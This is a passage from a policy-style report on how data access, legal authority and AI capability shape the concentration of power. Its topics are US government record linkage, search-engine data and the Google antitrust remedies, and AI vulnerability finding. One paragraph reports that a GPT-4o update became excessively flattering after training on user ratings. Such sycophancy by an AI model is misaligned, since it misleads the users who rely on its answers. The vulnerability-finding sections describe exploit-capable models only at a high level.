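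If discoveries spread between the companies within weeks, most of that gap would disappear. Several projects with similar capabilities could also check one another. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties more effectively when their own models are as good as the ones they are examining, and an army can buy from more than one supplier. Forethought recommends sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent groups and using multiple suppliers for military AI.

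Competition between companies does less to limit concentration inside each of them. Five companies with equally good models could each replace their researchers with them, leaving a few executives in control. A head of state might also be able to demand access to all five companies' models on national security grounds, and would then not need any one company to have a lead.

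## Linking government records on a large scale

Governments hold records that rivals cannot buy, because the law requires people to supply them. These include tax returns, visa applications and benefit claims. Agencies usually keep these records in separate databases, each with its own purpose. A government that joins the databases can learn things that no single database shows, such as where someone with an expired visa now lives. The United States has been joining several of its largest databases since 2025, and the resulting lawsuits have made many technical details public.

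### Matching records without a shared identifier

Joining two databases is simple if both list people under the same number. Often they don't. An immigration agency may file people under a number that the tax authority has never used, and a hospital may have misspelt a name. Record linkage is the set of methods for deciding which records describe the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published its standard theory in 1969, and many systems still follow roughly these steps:

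1. Clean the data, so that "Wm. O'Neil" and "ONEIL, WILLIAM" take the same form.
2. Sort the records into groups, for example by date of birth, and compare only records in the same group. Comparing two complete files of 300 million people would take 9 × 10^16 comparisons. With about 30,000 possible dates of birth, grouping cuts this to 3 × 10^12.
3. Score each pair by how much more likely its agreements and disagreements would be if both records belonged to one person than if they belonged to two.
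4. Accept the pairs with high scores, reject those with low scores, and have a person check the ones in between.

Suppose two agencies hold records on the same million people. If we pick one record from each at random, the odds that they describe the same person are about one to a million. Dates of birth agree in, say, 96 per cent of true matches (the rest contain errors) and in one of every 24,000 unrelated pairs. Agreement on date of birth therefore multiplies the odds by 0.96 × 24,000, or about 23,000. Suppose also that surnames agree in 95 per cent of true matches. If the two records share a surname that one person in 100 has, the odds rise by another factor of 95, to about 2.2 to 1 in favour of a match. If only one person in 1,000 had that surname, the odds would be about 22 to 1.

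This multiplication treats the fields as independent, which they are not. Twins share a surname, a date of birth and often an address. Errors are also more frequent in communities where a few surnames are very common, because people there are harder to tell apart.

Once the records are linked, an official can search for everyone who meets several conditions, such as having an expired visa and a recent tax return from Ohio. Language models extend such searches to case notes and scanned letters, which older software could store but not interpret.

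### Pairings and errors

There are n(n−1)/2 ways to pair n databases, so doubling their number from ten to twenty raises the number of pairings from 45 to 190. If every pairing were equally useful, value would rise 4.2-fold, which would be increasing returns provided that the other inputs no more than doubled.

Some pairs of databases are far more useful to link than others. Tax and immigration records together can locate a person, while boat licences and school meal records together reveal very little. A third source for the same address also adds less than the first. The value of linking probably grows quickly while a government joins its most informative databases and slowly after that.

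Errors also accumulate. The table assumes 300 million people, a 0.1 per cent chance that any one link attaches a stranger's record to a person, and independent errors. A government can link every database to one central file or match each pair of databases separately.

| Databases | Possible pairings | People with at least one wrong record, central file | People with at least one wrong record, every pair matched |
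|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 45 | 2.7 million | 13.2 million |
| 20 | 190 | 5.6 million | 51.9 million |

A central file limits the damage, which is one reason governments like universal identity numbers. But a mistake in the central file spreads to every database that relies on it.

### The March 2025 order and the laws it met

American officials proposed a computerised national data centre in the 1960s. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts the history. After a public outcry, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without consent except in listed circumstances. One exception is for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the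 record. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching between agencies, but specified that they did not authorise a "national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" held by different agencies.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) on 20 March to eliminate what it calls information silos. Agency heads had to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" for finding waste, fraud and abuse, and had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered sharing. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties.

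A president can override earlier executive orders but not acts of Congress, and the order required access only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". In December 2025 a member of the House of Representatives introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into statute, and the House referred it to a committee. The larger disputes have been about what existing statutes allow.

### Checking the citizenship of voters

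Since 1986, government offices have used a system called SAVE to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. An official could look up only one person at a time and normally needed an immigration number, which most people born in the United States do not have. On 25 March 2025, a second executive order told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE, to help states verify the citizenship of registered voters.

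The rebuilt system lets a state check people in bulk by uploading a spreadsheet of names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, whose master file covers everyone who has a number. The agency tells DHS which fields matched and whether the person has died, and sends a citizenship code. It also sends the full Social Security number if the state supplied only the last four digits. If the code suggests that a voter is foreign and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches further databases. The two agencies signed their data-sharing agreement on 15 May and launched the system a week later.

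Even a correct match can produce a wrong answer. People who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration until they want a new card or claim a benefit, so the master file may still list them as foreigners. According to a 2025 internal DHS document quoted in the court opinion, such gaps "could cause incomplete or false results". DHS had to correct information it had sent to at least five states, according to the ProPublica and Texas Tribune investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes*.

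Texas ran its whole list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens, The Fulcrum reports. Counties then found that hundreds of these voters had registered through the state's Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Travis County, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026).

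If that share held across the state, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 680 people, or one Texas voter in 26,000. Because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare, a system can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about a quarter of the people it flags. PolitiFact cites a count of about 10,000 referrals for investigation from 49.5 million registrations. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced 49,500 false alarms. Such errors are rare but serious for the people affected, since some eligible voters lost their registration after they failed to answer a letter.

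The district court struck down the new SAVE on 22 June 2026, finding that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. On 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government use it again while the case continues. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* gives the vote as 6 to 3. The majority thought a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the older privacy rules, because it forbids officials to restrict sending citizenship information to DHS "notwithstanding any other provision" of law.

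The ruling also helps a larger project. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the administration is compiling lists of the adult citizens in each state. EPIC, a privacy organisation and a plaintiff in the SAVE case, has sued to stop a planned federal database of citizens.

### Tax and health records for immigration enforcement

In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. The law allows the IRS to disclose addresses for non-tax criminal investigations. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the data.

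The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, less than 4 per cent of those requested. It matched 42,695 of them by name and taxpayer number, without comparing ICE's address with its own. ICE's address field only had to contain a number with as many digits as a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". A single ICE employee received all the results.

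In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the IRS's agreement to share data with ICE, because the tax code permits the disclosure of addresses in response to a proper request. But on 8 September it upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had used, because ICE did not have to supply real addresses and the results went to people other than the investigators working on each case. A court in Massachusetts has separately forbidden ICE to use the data it has already received. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that, at an October hearing on the government's appeal, judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

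These rulings allow large requests, but they make each record take a lot of human time. If an investigator can personally handle 200 cases a year, 1.28 million cases would occupy 6,400 investigators for a year. AI could fill in the forms, but it could not satisfy a rule that a particular official must be working on the case. Such legal requirements preserve the dependence on human staff that AI might otherwise remove, as in the previous section's account of coups.

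ICE has also obtained health records. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in December 2025 that ICE could receive contact and location details from Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, according to CBS News' *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling*. In January, Medicaid officials improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE. ICE passed it to the software company Palantir, which runs an app that shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Palantir says it has since purged the data (LAist, 2026). In September, Chhabria barred ICE from accessing data on immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

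It is easier for a court to block a transfer of records than to undo one that has already happened. In the tax case, the appeals judges called the harm from unlawful disclosures "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

### Permission as the scarce input

None of these programmes needs much computing power. A computer that compares ten million pairs of records a second would finish the 3 × 10^12 comparisons in the earlier example in about three and a half days. Even a language model that read 20,000 tokens of text about each of 300 million people would process 6 × 10^12 tokens, which would cost $3 million at $0.50 per million tokens. A small company could afford that, but it could not obtain the records.

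The scarce input for linking records is legal authority. In the SAVE case, courts blocked the system in June and allowed it to resume in September, and computing costs played no part in either decision. A government that needs more chips has to buy them, but it can seek more legal authority from its own legislature or reinterpret an existing law. Legal limits therefore restrain a government only as long as it obeys courts and lacks the votes to change the rules.

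Contractors have a second scarce input, familiarity with the government's own systems. In April 2025 ICE commissioned Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for choosing whom to arrest and tracking each case through to deportation. According to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, ICE avoided a competition by adding the work to an existing contract. The first five and a half months cost $30 million, less than a quarter of the estimated compute cost of Google's Gemini Ultra.

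ICE's justification for choosing Palantir depends on work the company had already done. Its software was taking in data from several agencies and had security approval, which can take months to obtain. The software also resolved conflicts between databases so that each person had "one consolidated record". *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (Axios, 2025) quotes the justification, which calls Palantir the "only source" that could deliver in time. The claim is self-serving for both parties, but it is plausible, and each new contract makes it more so. By December, Palantir had begun work for another agency that cooperates with ICE, according to *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025).

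### What Chinese firms gain from state data

The American cases show what a state gains from its records, but companies can gain from them too. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) studied this among Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. A company that works for the police may get to train its software on police video, and can then reuse what it has learnt in products for shops or banks.

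To separate the effect of data from the effect of money, they compared contracts from police agencies that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from agencies that had few. Both kinds of contract bring revenue and prestige, but the first also gives the firm much more video. Firms with these data-rich contracts later released substantially more commercial software than the others. Stronger firms might be better at winning data-rich contracts, but the two groups showed no sign of diverging before they received the contracts.

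In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao tested whether this relationship also helps the state. They combined reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest with records of nearly three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. The economists could not directly measure whether the technology prevented protests, so they used the weather, which affects how many people go out into the streets. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

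Companies that won these contracts released about 49 per cent more software in the two years afterwards than in the two years before. Together the results describe a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, which give firms data and revenue, and better products help the police suppress later protests.

The loop strengthens the state against its citizens, but the evidence that it concentrates the industry is weaker. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. The data in both studies also end before the current generation of general-purpose models. Police video is unusually valuable for training facial recognition, whereas twenty million tax records would improve a language model much less.

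### Local knowledge at the centre

Even a government with full legal access to its records may understand them less well than the people who collected them. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this case for decentralisation.

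In a talk on their work, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) state the rule of organisational design they start from: "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." For example, a shop manager who knows the customers should choose the stock, because explaining everything to headquarters would take too long. But AI can turn the manager's know-how into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters process information from thousands of shops at once. Decisions should then move to headquarters.

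Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, and warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, Goldfarb agrees that the framework highlights a real possibility. But AI can also give local managers knowledge that was held centrally. A shop manager with a good model can benefit from headquarters' market research without giving up any decisions. Much therefore depends on who owns the data and who has the right to act on it.

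A long-standing objection concerns tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. A machine that watches an experienced mechanic may learn some of it. But it cannot learn from things that nobody recorded, such as a caseworker's memory that a family moved out after a fire, and Hayek's argument is strongest for knowledge of this kind. The Texas voters are a less clear-cut case, because state offices already had on file the proof of citizenship that the federal file lacked. Linking one more database could have corrected many of the errors.

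A further objection is that people distort what they report once they know how the centre will use it. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets. A central check can also become a formality, as in the IRS exchange, where any number of the right length passed the check on the address field. More computing power does not correct a field that someone filled in only to pass the check. Camera footage and payment records are harder for subordinates to falsify, so central control should advance fastest where machines collect the data directly.

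The people described in the records can also respond by avoiding the programs that collect them. Immigrants who expect the IRS to give ICE their addresses may stop filing tax returns, and patients may avoid Medicaid. The government would lose revenue and public health information, and the linked database would become less accurate about the people it was meant to find. Nina Olson, whose organisation brought the successful tax case, told FedScoop that "trust in the tax system depends on protection of taxpayer information".

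### Data brokers, researchers and journalists

Small actors can link records too, if they can get them. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital records from which the state had removed the names. She identified the governor's medical records by matching date of birth, sex and postal code. She later estimated that these three facts were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

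Data brokers combine public records with purchase histories, phone locations and other commercial user data, then sell the resulting profiles. These profiles give other buyers a partial substitute for government records, which weakens a government's monopoly on detailed files about its citizens. But governments also buy from brokers, which can make legal limits on the state less effective. For example, a police force that buys location data may avoid the warrant it would need to demand the same data from a phone company.

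Journalists have used linked data against powerful people. For the Panama Papers in 2016, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists gave several hundred reporters a searchable collection of 11.5 million leaked documents from a Panamanian law firm. The reporters matched the names behind offshore companies to politicians and their relatives, and Iceland's prime minister resigned within days of publication. This work took good software and a lot of patience, but very little compute by the standards of an AI company. The reporters also depended on a leak, whereas a tax authority can require everyone to file a new return each year.

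## Search engines and the value of user data

Search companies also hold data that rivals cannot buy, but no law forces people to supply it. Every search shows what someone asked for and which result they chose, and the company records this at almost no extra cost. Economists have studied the value of this data closely, because several search companies have given them access to search logs and because courts and regulators have had to decide whether the data keeps Google dominant.

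### From clicks to rankings

A search engine keeps an index, a database of web pages. When someone types a query, ranking software decides which pages from the index to show and in what order. If most people who search for "jaguar speed" skip the first result and click on the third, the software can learn to move the third result to the top. Later users then find what they want sooner, which may attract more users, whose clicks improve the rankings again in a data feedback loop.

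Google has far more data on users' queries and clicks than anyone else. Its ranking system Navboost learns from 13 months of this data. Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine in the United States, would need more than 17 years to collect as much, or about 16 times as long, according to a court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Whether such a lead perpetuates itself depends on how much the extra data improves search results and how many users switch to a search engine because its results are better.

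### Popular and rare queries

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 per cent to all of it, without changing its algorithm. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for about 500 of the queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

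| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of all searches | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

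Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but much worse for rare ones. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Since the two rarest groups of queries made up 74 per cent of searches, they account for nearly all of the difference in overall quality.

How rare a query is also depends on the size of the search engine. A query that Cliqz saw once a week might reach Google hundreds of times in the same period, so Google has plenty of data on queries that are rare for Cliqz. Bing is much larger than Cliqz, and rare queries make up a smaller share of its searches. Over a year, about 39 per cent of Bing's searches were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

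The rounding used in the experiment may exaggerate the value of the last portion of data. To simulate having 90 per cent of its data, Cliqz multiplied each click count by 0.9 and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it. If Cliqz had deleted a random tenth of its clicks, nine out of ten such pages would have kept theirs. Klein and colleagues point out biases in the other direction, since they did not retrain the algorithm on less data or add the random noise that comes with small samples. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

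### How quickly quality rises

Larger search engines show diminishing returns too. In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues used logs from two search engines to follow thousands of new queries as they gathered their first 1,000 clicks. The share of searches that led to a click rose by about two percentage points, from around 70 per cent. In the raw data, popular queries did about 20 points better than rare ones, apparently mostly because popular queries are easier to answer.

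A gain of two percentage points may still matter commercially. He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, give the example of a newcomer that reaches 60 per cent without any user data while established search engines reach 70 per cent. Gaining two or three points would then close 20 to 30 per cent of the gap.

They also found that data on one query helps with others. When they grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by the pages people clicked on, there were about a tenth as many distinct intentions as queries. More data made it easier to connect an unusual phrasing to a common one, so a search engine with more users needs fewer searches for each wording.

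In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi (2020) also found, using logs from Yahoo, that search results improved faster for queries whose users had longer search histories. For example, a search engine that knows which users are programmers can learn from their clicks that programmers who type "python" want the language, while other people may want the snake. A search engine with longer user histories could therefore improve faster than a rival with the same number of users. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they warn that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. But Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found no sign that search results became less accurate when search engines started keeping users' data for less time.

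In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's logs to trace how often users clicked on the top result as searches accumulated for 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. To separate better rankings from changes in who was searching, they counted only the changes in clicks that resulted from Bing putting a different page at the top.

The click rate rose almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of searches, by roughly half a percentage point per doubling. This fits the earlier studies fairly well. For example, between 300 and 1,900 searches, He and colleagues found a gain of about two points, while Allcott and colleagues' curve gives 1.5 points.

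A logarithmic curve keeps rising, but each equal gain requires doubling the data. The gap between two search engines on this curve therefore depends on the ratio of their data. If Google has 16 times as much data as Bing, Bing is four doublings behind, and it stays that far behind if both double their data.

Allcott and colleagues calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Using the court's 16-to-1 ratio in their formula instead gives about 26 per cent. These estimates come from new queries, so applying them to all searches requires strong assumptions, as the economists acknowledge.

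### Why people stay with Google

Better results strengthen the loop only if they attract users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for about two and a half months.

When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent accepted. When the payments ended and these people had to choose again, a third stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

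A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who accepted were still using it. Some had come to prefer Bing, but 42 per cent of those who kept it said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid, by reversing the order of its ordinary search results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error includes both no effect and a fall of nine points.

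Because both effects are so weak, the feedback loop is also weak. In Allcott and colleagues' model, feedback from data adds only about 1 per cent to any change in market share, so a policy that directly shifted ten percentage points of the market would shift about another 0.1 points through feedback. They also simulated several ways of helping Bing.

| Change | Google's share of the US desktop market | Effect on the average user per year |
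|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its click data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Users choose a search engine when they install Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Data sharing does so little partly because people who never try Bing wouldn't notice that it had improved. Even so, the simulation understates what data could do over a longer period, because it leaves out companies' investment decisions. Klein and colleagues describe a theory by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. A small company with a better idea then has little reason to develop it, because the market leader can copy it at lower cost. Investors anticipate this and invest elsewhere, and the leader has less need to innovate too. In this theory, data protects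 the leader by discouraging rivals from entering the market, an effect that an experiment with two existing search engines cannot measure.

### The ruling against Google

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers about $26 billion a year under exclusive contracts to make Google the default search engine.

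Mehta treated user data, which he called scale, as one of the main ways the contracts harmed competition. The contracts brought Google billions of queries to learn from and kept rivals from collecting enough data to compete. According to *What's Behind the Antitrust Ruling Against Google*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he also recognised that Google's search engine was better than its competitors'. These findings are compatible, because part of Google's quality may come from data it gained through the contracts.

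The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop all payments for default placement. Mehta rejected both requests in his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for placement because ending the payments could cripple some of the companies that receive them. He also declined to require screens that ask users to choose a search engine, which is consistent with Allcott and colleagues' finding that such screens change little.

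However, he ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some of its data on users' behaviour, but not its advertising data, with "qualified competitors". These competitors pay only the marginal cost of the data, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. Google must also sell them search results and advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

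The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, worries that Mehta narrowed the data-sharing proposals so much that they may not work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its closest rival's, so access to a small part of it may not be enough.

### AI companies as qualified competitors

AI companies can qualify to receive Google's data. When Mehta ruled on liability, no witness had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing, tens of millions of people were using chatbots for questions they would previously have typed into Google. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance into this new market, so he also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app.

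Mehta settled the details in a second ruling on 5 December 2025, also titled *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The judgment covers AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. To qualify for the data, a company has to meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in or with Google's markets. It must qualify again every year, so that it can't collect the data and then abandon its plans. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble meeting these requirements.

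OpenAI may gain more from the data than a traditional search engine would. Few people use Bing, so it could improve without many people noticing. OpenAI already has a huge audience but has collected search clicks for a much shorter time than Google, so its users would notice better results immediately.

### The appeal and the European order

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly and bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to overturn the verdict and argues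 that it won its position by competing on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google and the enforcers also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the district court the enforcers are demanding more than the order requires.

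The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives rival search engines a separate right to Google's search data. In September 2026 Google appealed against the European Commission's decision on how Google must share the data, saying that it would expose people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Privacy is particularly hard to protect with rare queries, because a query that only one person has ever typed may identify them. If a regulator removes such queries to protect privacy, it also removes the data that small search engines need most.

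### Conversations instead of clicks

AI assistants also collect data from their users, but it is harder to learn from. A click is a short, comparable signal, and thousands of people may provide one for the same query. A conversation may end because the user got a good answer, gave up or was interrupted. Users can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem.

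Language models also depend less on having seen a particular question before. A search engine may need click data to match two differently worded queries that mean the same thing, whereas a language model can usually match them from the words. This should weaken the advantage that large search engines have on rare queries.

The industry's history also suggests that a company can build a good assistant without many users. Google had by far the most search data in 2022, yet OpenAI, which had no search engine, released the first widely popular chatbot. DeepSeek and xAI later approached the frontier with far fewer users than the leaders, as the opening section described. Some newcomers may have benefited indirectly from the leaders' users by training on answers from the leaders' models, but they did not need to attract as many users first.

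Developers nevertheless want the data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train on their conversations, and extended the storage period to five years for those who agreed. This shows that the company expects to benefit, but not how much. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like the one at Cliqz that varies the amount of conversation data for an AI assistant and keeps everything else the same.

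Search data can also help assistants directly. Many assistants look up web pages before they answer, a method called grounding, and a model that receives poor pages is likely to give a poor answer. Google can use its own index and rankings for this, while a rival has to build an index or buy access to one. Google's advantage in search may therefore carry over to its assistant, even if conversations with users add little as training data.

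### Data from completed tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, may produce more useful data than chatbots do, because their tasks have clearer outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer accepts a refund or complains again. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, gave an early example in September 2025. It had trained its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted the suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the share that programmers accepted was 28 per cent higher.

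Rare failures could matter for agents the way rare queries matter for search. If a certain mistake occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day sees it about ten times a day, while a company with 1,000 tasks a day sees it about once every three months. The smaller company's agent may do equally well on ordinary tasks, but it will take much longer to become reliable enough for work in which a single mistake is very expensive.

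This advantage has two limits. First, developers can replace some of this data with practice problems. Second, much of the most valuable data belongs to business customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on such customers' data by default. A bank that uses an agent for compliance work may therefore learn more from the agent's mistakes than the agent's developer does.

Personal assistants can create the same lock-in as the workplace agents in the opening section, unless users can take their history to a competitor.

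## Finding software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, steal data or take control of a computer. Searching open-source software for vulnerabilities requires no proprietary data, because the code is public. Open-source software includes Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and many of the programs that websites and phones depend on. The search requires a capable model, computing power and some security expertise, all of which anyone with enough money can buy unless a developer withholds its best model.

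The work has four main stages: finding the few suspicious places in millions of lines of code, recognising what is wrong there, confirming that the flaw is real, and writing a fix that does not break anything else. Defenders often confirm a flaw by building an exploit (a working attack) and testing it on their own machines. Cheap models can already recognise many flaws in short pieces of code. Stronger models and larger budgets seem to matter more for searching and confirming.

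### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to offer to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found many flaws that were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), around 40 organisations had access by early May, including the 12 members of Glasswing. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a week earlier that the White House,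 citing national security, was urging Anthropic not to admit more.

This arrangement concentrated access to the model more than it concentrated the benefits. When a Glasswing member fixed a flaw in shared open-source software, everyone who installed the update was safer. But only the selected organisations could use the model on their own private code. A small company outside the programme could not buy the same service, and how much it lost depends on whether cheaper models could have done the same work.

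### Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, soon argued that they could. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes a test of eight small or cheap models on one of Anthropic's showcased discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave each model the function (a self-contained block of code) containing the flaw and some information about where the function's data came from. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

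The old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on several conditions at once. Only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, and another came close. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as secure. In a third test, on a short program that looked dangerous but was safe, several small models did better than much larger ones. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because a model's skill at one security task is a poor guide to its skill at the next. Part of the third test dates from May 2025, and he notes that newer Claude models pass it.

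Finding a flaw in a function that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it among thousands of functions. Fort acknowledges this, and that some of his prompts contained hints about what to look for. He describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. However, tools and the ability to run code would have helped the models, and they had neither.

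False alarms were a more serious problem. Fort later tested seven models on both the flawed FreeBSD function and a repaired version. They flagged the flawed version in all 20 runs and the repaired version in 13 of 19. At those rates, a search of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would flag the flawed function and about 680 sound ones. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one. Even so, flagging the flawed version doesn't show that a model can recognise a vulnerability if it flags nearly everything.

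### Searching whole files and whole programs

Semgrep, another company that sells security software, repeated the exercise with less guidance in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws but asked models to find the vulnerability in the whole file. It ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus eight times each.

When given the whole FreeBSD file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only two of 40 runs. With the OpenBSD file, they did so once. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained an important part of the FreeBSD flaw in all 16 of their runs, and Qwen did so in six of eight. But only four of 40 answers mentioned all three components of the OpenBSD flaw, and one of those four concluded that the code was safe.

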